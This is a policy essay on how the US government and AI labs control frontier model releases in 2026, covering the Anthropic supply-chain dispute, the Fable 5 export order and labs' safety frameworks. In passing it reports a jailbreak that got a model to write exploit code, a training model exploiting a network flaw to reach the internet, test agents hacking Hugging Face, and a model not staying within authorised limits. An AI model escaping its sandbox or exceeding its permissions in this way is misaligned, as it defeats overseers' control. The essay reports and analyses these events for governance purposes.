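The military began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy Anthropic wrote for government customers. That September, it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the company's account of what followed, taken from a court petition. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei refused to drop those two, and the talks collapsed in February 2026.

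President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. Those contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

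Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. One challenge went before a federal judge in San Francisco. The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that this act gives an excluded company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

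The two courts reached opposite conclusions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March and ruled in August that it violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

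Much of the Washington case depended on the words "otherwise manipulate" in the 2018 Act. The majority took them to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a supplier can be a risk even if it acts openly, as Anthropic does when it builds limits into Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling, and held that the department did not have to show any bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the Act did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

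Anthropic says the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor. This is its lawyers' worst case, but it is plausible for AI companies because nearly all of them train their models to refuse some requests. A supplier that wants defence work now has a reason to agree with the Pentagon on each of those refusals before signing a contract.

The company also complained about procedure. According to its brief (Anthropic, 2026), it received notice of the designation on 4 March but did not receive the formal determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. The majority treated the procedural failings as harmless because a hearing beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's decision. This reasoning offers little protection to the next company, since an official who has made up his mind can nearly always claim that a hearing would not have changed it.

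On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case. The designation stands until the full court agrees to do so. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

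The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what Anthropic forbids. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that the company's terms bar "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He asked who was in the department's supply chain besides weapons developers. Anthropic's petition mentions only the two limits. Michael may have been describing the company's ordinary commercial terms, or reading the limit on autonomous weapons very broadly. The difference matters because a ban on all weapons work would make Claude useless to most defence contractors.

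Excluding Anthropic was easier because OpenAI and Google accepted the kind of terms it had refused. Although Anthropic could keep its own models out of uses it objected to, it could not stop the Pentagon from finding another model.

The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. CNBC reported that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that in May, government lawyers defended the label in court while officials worked out how to use the company's Mythos model against cyber threats. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). A developer with a smaller commercial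 business might have had to give in.

### The order that switched off Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model.

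The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Lutnick's legal power was over exports, but in practice his order led to Americans losing access too. It also cut off Anthropic's foreign researchers from a model some of them had presumably helped to build.

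Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, which supplied Anthropic with chips and money. They had got Anthropic's model, Fable, to find several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites public reports that an American company took the concern to senior officials, but does not name the company.

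The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation also lets Commerce send a particular company a letter saying it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Officials call this an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic Export Controls Directive* (2026), Commerce had regularly used such letters for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never on anything like this scale.

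Mayer Brown found both grounds stretched. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also concluded that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export. A rule about intelligence services in certain countries is an odd basis for a licence requirement that also covers people with no connection to them, such as a Canadian accountant. The government's best argument was the factual one that the models' hacking abilities were on public record and foreign spies would plainly want them.

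No court ruled on the order while it was in force. Anthropic obeyed it but protested in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. A lawsuit by Anthropic would probably have taken longer than a negotiation, and it would have been against the department that could lift the order.

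Commerce restored access in two stages. On 26 June it sent a letter exempting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos. Fortune (2026) noted that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls, and customers got Fable back the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that a single new filter, aimed at the technique Amazon had found, ended the 18-day standoff. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter stops the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

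It is hard to judge whether the order prevented any harm. Anthropic reports that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and that weaker models found the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders could check it because most of the models named were on sale. Anthropic also says that government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong, both before and after the change. The government did not publish its letter or its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell what persuaded it on 12 June or what had changed by 30 June.

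Just Security reported that some people suspected officials were punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute, but it gave no evidence for this, and a later event suggests otherwise. On 26 June a second developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners known to the government, because the government had asked it to. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but both companies ended up letting officials decide who got a model first.

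On the day Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic promised to give government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend them staff and computing power, and tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued earlier work, and the company describes all of it as collaboration, but it made these promises to officials who had just shown they could turn its products off. Lutnick said the two weeks had gone into ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

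### What a statute would change

In its protest of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic believed that Commerce's letter met none of these standards.

Congress had proposals that would give such a power a clearer legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled technology, an authority the letter relied on Commerce already having. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators think Commerce lacks that authority. Passing it would make an order like the June one easier to defend in court, but would not by itself require Commerce to publish its reasons or prove a danger.

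Spencer Ackerman says the draft bill that Anthropic supports would let regulators intervene only over a threat of many casualties or very costly damage. If so, the bill would make intervention much harder to justify. Officials would have struggled to meet that test with Amazon's report if weaker models could indeed do the same things. They might have met it by arguing that the jailbreak would lead to worse ones, so much would depend on whether the law required proof of harm or only a reasonable fear of it.

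### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, the heads of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They agreed to internal controls, risk assessments and outside reviews. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, "independent auditors" are to check whether systems work as their designers intended, and the companies will try to ensure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

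The accord appears to have no legal force. It sets no penalty for a company that ignores its auditors, and although systems are tested on whether they work as intended, the company decides what they are intended to do. The accord may still have some effect, since a signatory that hid an audit would embarrass itself and the president. Trump presents the accord as the industry regulating itself and has ruled out federal regulation, which some industry leaders had been asking for.

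On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* also names Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

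The Super Intelligence Force's charter is little more than Trump's post, which told it to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the country ahead in AI and the government's dealings with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. The post set no deadline and gave the group no authority. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), Reuters reported that the group has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play. That period would end in early February 2027 if it began with the announcement. The group will also examine how companies report hacks and other incidents, and what officials can do under existing law.

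That last task may be the most important. The Force cannot order a company to do anything, but its members run agencies that can. Michael's department had already blacklisted one of the signatories, and Ferguson's commission can investigate any of them. In June, Commerce also took Fable away from everyone, using powers it believed existing law gave it. Clayton has told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", so the group will probably use such powers sparingly when they could harm what it sees as an American lead.

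### Government as shareholder

By July 2026, the talks about government equity stakes had produced a proposal from OpenAI to give the government 5% of the company, then worth nearly $43 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Altman wanted every large American developer to put the same share into a public fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil. Such a fund would probably need an act of Congress. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed the idea. In the autumn, TIME asked Trump whether he would take stakes in the two companies, and he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

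The US government's deal with Intel is the model for taking a stake in a company. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for just under 10% of the chipmaker, which made it the largest shareholder. It got no seat on the board, but it can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its factories. The terms therefore protect the government's interest in Intel keeping control of its factories and leave other decisions to the company's managers.

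The price alone makes Intel's terms hard to copy. At a valuation of $852 billion, 9.9% of OpenAI would have cost about $84 billion, more than nine times the price of the same share of Intel. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the talks centred on companies handing over shares voluntarily, and the price may be why. It also reports critics' warnings that the government would be both shareholder and regulator. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, an order like the one against Fable would reduce the value of its holding, and an order against a competitor might raise it.

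A stake of that kind would not let the government appoint any of OpenAI's directors. The government gained more control over U.S. Steel when Nippon Steel bought the company. It took a "golden share", which gives it a veto over plant closures and certain other decisions but no ownership. A golden share in an AI developer could include a veto over model releases. Nobody has publicly proposed one, and a company would have little reason to agree unless it needed the government's approval for something else, as Nippon Steel did.

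### State control in China

The Chinese government has used small shareholdings of this sort for years. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. The stake appears in Chinese business records, but what the director does is much less clear. ByteDance, which also develops AI models, has said the arrangement concerns licences for its Chinese media services, and no public record shows the director deciding anything about a model.

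Evidence of limits on researchers' travel is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff could not travel freely because the company held their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the Chinese government published no such rule. If the reports are right, these researchers can hardly threaten to leave for a foreign competitor.

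Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI company that its Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the country's rules on exports and investment. Chinese law lets the government block foreign investments on security grounds. From the announcement alone, other founders could see that moving a company abroad might not put it beyond the government's reach.

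### Which powers the companies could refuse

| American measure | Legal basis | What a company could refuse | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain-risk label | Two procurement laws | The demand to drop its limits, at the cost of defence work | One label in force, with a rehearing request pending; a judge struck down the other |
| Export-control letter | 2018 export-control act and regulations | Nothing, short of winning in court | Commerce lifted it on 30 June |
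| White House accord | None | All of it | Six companies have signed |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president's announcement | Its requests, though not its members' own powers | Report probably due in early 2027 |
| Government stakes | None yet | All of it | Talk only |

Only the first two bound anyone, and they worked differently. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic for its restrictions but could not make it remove them, and by November Anthropic still had not done so. The Commerce Department got what it wanted in an afternoon because it was asking the company to stop something. A government can halt a model with an order if the company is unwilling to break the law, but to run a model for a purpose its makers reject, it needs their cooperation or another supplier.

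The voluntary measures are harder to separate from the binding ones than the table suggests. After June, every developer knew that Commerce could suspend a new model whenever it chose, so government requests to stage a release or let officials test a model early carry more weight. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Commerce had shown that its formal authority, even if doubtful, gave it real authority as long as nobody challenged it in court.

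### Who should have the last word

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters elect the president, Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts enforce them. If Anthropic's unelected managers can decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, they hold a power over national defence that citizens cannot vote to take away. A supplier can also change an AI model after delivery, which it cannot do with a rifle. The department told the court that Anthropic might withdraw its technology at any time over "ideological" views, and the majority thought this fear was reasonable.

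Anthropic's own warnings strengthen this argument, because a company that tells the public its product could threaten the world should expect an elected government to want control of it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank close to Trump cited these warnings to the D.C. Circuit in November.

The companies can answer that "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. The government's own lawyers usually decide what it covers, often in secret, and much surveillance law was written before a machine could read everyone's messages. Declining to sell something is also different from commanding the armed forces, and the Pentagon was able to buy from other companies and did so. On this view, the democratic argument justifies ending Anthropic's contract, and perhaps telling contractors which tools they may use on defence work, but it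 does not justify punishing the company for criticising the government, as Judge Lin found the other designation had done.

On Fable the disagreement is narrower, because Anthropic accepts that the state may block a release. The way the government acted in June weakened its claim to be acting for the public. Congress had not clearly given it the power, and it kept the order secret, so voters could not judge whether it had been right. It also singled out one company over a weakness that the company said its rivals' models shared. Just Security observed that unless the administration accepts broader safety rules for AI, its only option may be more private orders like this one. Trump ruled out broader safety rules in the autumn.

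## 2026: who decides whether a model is released

Unless a government steps in, as Commerce did with Fable, the developer decides whether to release a model, under a safety framework it wrote itself. The framework sets out what safeguards a model needs once it has certain abilities and who approves its release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

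### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

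The framework divides the work as follows:

- Testing: staff put the results of their tests in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each and the risk that remains.
- Advice: the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reads both reports. It can ask for deeper tests, recommend release, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions.
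- Decision: the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.
- Review: the board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.
- Information: employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's view on how capable the model is.

The advisers influence the chief executive by knowing the evidence better than he does, but they depend heavily on him. He or his designate appoints them for one-year terms and chooses their chair, who has the final say within the group. The chief executive can also decide without them, and OpenAI states that they cannot "filibuster".

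The committee has a stronger position because it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation rather than the company. Stokel-Walker explains that, under the 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. It can therefore object to the thresholds themselves as well as to a model that fails them.

OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May to comply with Californian and European law, refers readers to the Preparedness Framework on who decides whether to deploy a model. Stokel-Walker described the same division of powers in November.

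### A release that the advisers oppose

Suppose tests suggest that a new model has crossed the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The advisers think skilled attackers could get round its safeguards, and recommend releasing the model only to a few vetted security companies. The chief executive disagrees, accepts the risk and schedules a public release in five days. The framework allows this, so only the committee or the board can stop him.

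The advisers needed the two reports and enough time to order further tests, while the chief executive needed only their recommendation and reasons, and could decide in an afternoon. The committee has to find out that he approved the release over the advisers' objections, and why they objected. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports, but it does not require the chief executive to tell the committee when he overrules the advisers, or set a waiting period between his decision and the release. OpenAI may have these rules in unpublished documents, such as the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

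If the members need two days to study the evidence and a third to meet and vote, they can stop the release only if they hear of the dispute within two days. If they hear on the fourth day, they vote two days after the release. A late vote could still make OpenAI withdraw the model from its own service, as Anthropic withdrew Fable in June, but it could not undo an attack already carried out with the model. If OpenAI had published the model for anyone to download, it could not get the copies back.

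The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, would probably hear about a major release in time because he has access to the company's board meetings. But managers cannot tell him about a problem they have not understood. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, before the Hugging Face hack, but OpenAI did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A duty to report every overruled objection, combined with a fixed delay before release, would prevent late notice, but it would not help when managers have missed a problem's significance.

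### Astra and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's rules for Critical models were first tested in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company classed the model as Critical on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities.

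When OpenAI wrote the 2025 framework, it expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, eleven days after the announcement about Astra. OpenAI was therefore working out what a Critical model required while preparing to release one. Some of this was unavoidable, because nobody had experience with such a model. But the people who wanted to release Astra worked for the company that was setting the standard Astra had to meet.

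eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning that summer while it strengthened its safeguards. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and reward. The company says it restarted the run on 28 August.

A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training used a flaw in the network's settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IThome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published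 in November, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

| Decision | What is known about who made it | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Release Astra in stages | OpenAI announced it; under the framework the chief executive or his designate decides | What the advisers recommended, and whether the committee set conditions |
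| Pause training in August | OpenAI announced it | Who proposed it and who could have refused |
| Pause training and evaluation in September | OpenAI announced it; Altman and Brockman later defended it | Whether the committee asked for it, and who approved the restart |
| Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI confirmed it | Who decided, and what the model must do to be released |

The two delays Kolter described in court came before all four decisions in the table, so they do not show whether his committee had any part in those decisions.

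The pauses are evidence that OpenAI's managers will accept a real loss for safety. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause hurt the company competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. But nothing public suggests that managers wanted to continue and somebody else stopped them. One of OpenAI's models had also just broken into another company's systems, and regulators and journalists were watching. The hypothetical dispute above, in which the chief executive wants to go ahead, has not happened in public since the restructuring.

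### Models used only inside the company

A developer can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, so a rule about releases would not have stopped them. California's attorney general alleges that the hack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

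Staff who use a new model for practical work can connect it to the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems. A model with that access could steal data or weaken the safeguards on later models, and it can also speed up the research that produces those models. If someone objects only when the company proposes a public release, the company may already have taken much of the risk.

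OpenAI's rules cover some internal use of models. The Preparedness Framework applies to important agents used only inside the company if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. Before the company uses a model rated High in cybersecurity capability on a large scale internally, it must also have protection against the model pursuing aims of its own. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get round the people and systems overseeing it.

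The procedure OpenAI described in November goes further than either. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. But it writes that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. That wording appears to let managers choose which internal uses their overseers review. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, which may not help it oversee a model that OpenAI has no plans to release.

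OpenAI has also built what it calls a Control Room. IThome reports that research jobs stop producing further output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team does not have to build its own off switch. This makes a decision to stop much easier to carry out, but whoever gives the order still has to learn of the problem in time.

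### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original version, as quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, implicitly required the company to pause training of more powerful models if its safety work fell behind. In a later version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised that if safeguards were not ready in time, it would reduce the risk to acceptable levels until they were. That version also kept the role of Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who carries out the policy.

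Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful rival and leave the world no safer. But in a close race, a company will seldom have the significant lead that the rule requires before it must pause. If three companies within a few months of each other all adopted Anthropic's rule, none would have to pause, however dangerous their models became. A company would also have to judge its own lead using guesses about its rivals' unreleased models.

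OpenAI's framework has a weaker clause of this kind. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It must first confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit how far standards can fall in one step, but several companies following the same clause could each lower their standards a little in turn.

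Anthropic still slowed down after dropping the pledge. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company delayed pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Its managers can still choose to wait, but outsiders have a weaker promise to hold them to.

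Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust more access to information in April. Under version 3.2, Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly. The trustees can request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, and the company needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. These rights should help the trustees learn about a dangerous model earlier, but the trustees can still halt a release only through the directors they elect.

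If those directors dismissed the chief executive over a release, their decision would probably survive a shareholder lawsuit. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argues that the board of a public benefit corporation could dismiss its chief executive even if it openly expected the share price to collapse. The directors would have to show that they had considered shareholders' interests through a reasonable process.

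### The other developers, and how the rules score

At the other three large American developers, the chain of command leads to one executive:

| Developer | Who runs the AI work | Who can overrule them | Who can restrain that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive | Alphabet's board |
| Meta | Alexandr Wang, at the superintelligence laboratory | Mark Zuckerberg | A board elected by shareholders, among whom he has most of the votes |
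| xAI, within SpaceX | Elon Musk | Nobody inside the company | A board whose majority his own shares elect |

No body like OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trust oversees any of the three. Control at Google depends least on one person, because Pichai can be dismissed like an ordinary chief executive.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI compared the published frameworks of twelve companies. They based 65 weighted criteria on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every company on each criterion and published a quotation and their reasoning with each of the 780 scores. The four groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them, and governs the whole process.

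Anthropic scored highest overall with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18% overall and 20% on governance. A company that copied the best practice found among the twelve would have scored 75% on governance, 55 points above the median, which was the widest gap in any of the four groups. The companies could have copied much better rules, and writing them required no scientific breakthrough, since other industries have long known how to separate the people who take risks from the people who check them.

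Few companies had such a separation. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for having a Responsible Scaling Officer or a similar post, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning something close to one. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks also left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, but OpenAI's is fairly clear that the chief executive does.

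The study describes limits to its scores. They measure whether a company has put a commitment in writing, which is weak evidence of how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it, and the scoring involves judgment. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite and most of what OpenAI did in 2026.

### A test for a real stop

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask a company for evidence that someone can use a power to stop. The company must name the person who owns the decision, not a committee or job title, and give the date the arrangement took effect. It must also give a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. Finally, it must identify a time when someone used the power, or tested it in front of independent observers, or admit that there has been none.

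OpenAI's committee meets part of this standard. It has had the power to halt a release since October 2025, and Kolter testified to a specific number of requests for delay, two. But there is no public record of the committee halting a release that the chief executive insisted on. Its chair is publicly named, but the power belongs to the committee as a whole. For Anthropic's trust, the names and the date are public, but no number is, and the trust is not known to have stopped a release.

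Rosenbacke and colleagues give more weight to the number of decisions that changed after a challenge than to a count of stops, which can understate a body's influence. They say they would rather read that a company has stopped nothing than a description of its process. Their test cannot show whether an objection was right. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, which they declare as an interest.

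### Embedded evaluators

An outside evaluator could supply some of the missing evidence. In September 2026 Altman matched Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research: a team of six will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
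- METR: it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is a narrower task than the one it had proposed.
- Transluce: it has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. It cannot publish results about models used only inside the company.
- Goodfire: its researchers will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

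None of the outside evaluators can stop a release. None will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules either, though thezvi regards such checks as an evaluator's main job. They have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

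The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn called this a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. thezvi shares the criticism but welcomes the agreements as a first step, because OpenAI chose capable partners and no one had forced it to choose any. OpenAI links the agreements to the White House accord.

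Timing limits the evaluators' influence as much as access does. OpenAI began releasing Astra 28 days after concluding that it might be Critical. Apollo's assessment will take more than four times that long. Unless evaluators start well before a release or report as they go, they will often describe a model that customers already use. Their work would matter more if urgent findings went straight to the Safety and Security Committee, which has to rely on others for evidence.

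Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who also work inside the companies they watch. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that the comparison leaves out why bank supervision works: the bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and ultimately freeze a product. They propose paying evaluators from a fund that all the laboratories contribute to. They also propose giving a supervisor whom the laboratory cannot dismiss a contractual right to stop it from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

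A contract could create that power quickly, but a company facing a halt to years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede this and think a law would eventually have to replace the contract. Legal powers can also go unused. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it had not used the strongest one by the time the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

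Altman and Brockman proposed a different remedy around the end of November. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and each would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing the next threshold. This would address the complaint behind Anthropic's February change, that a careful company falls behind by waiting. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of a text) and other tests. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures come from internal code that outsiders cannot check. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.
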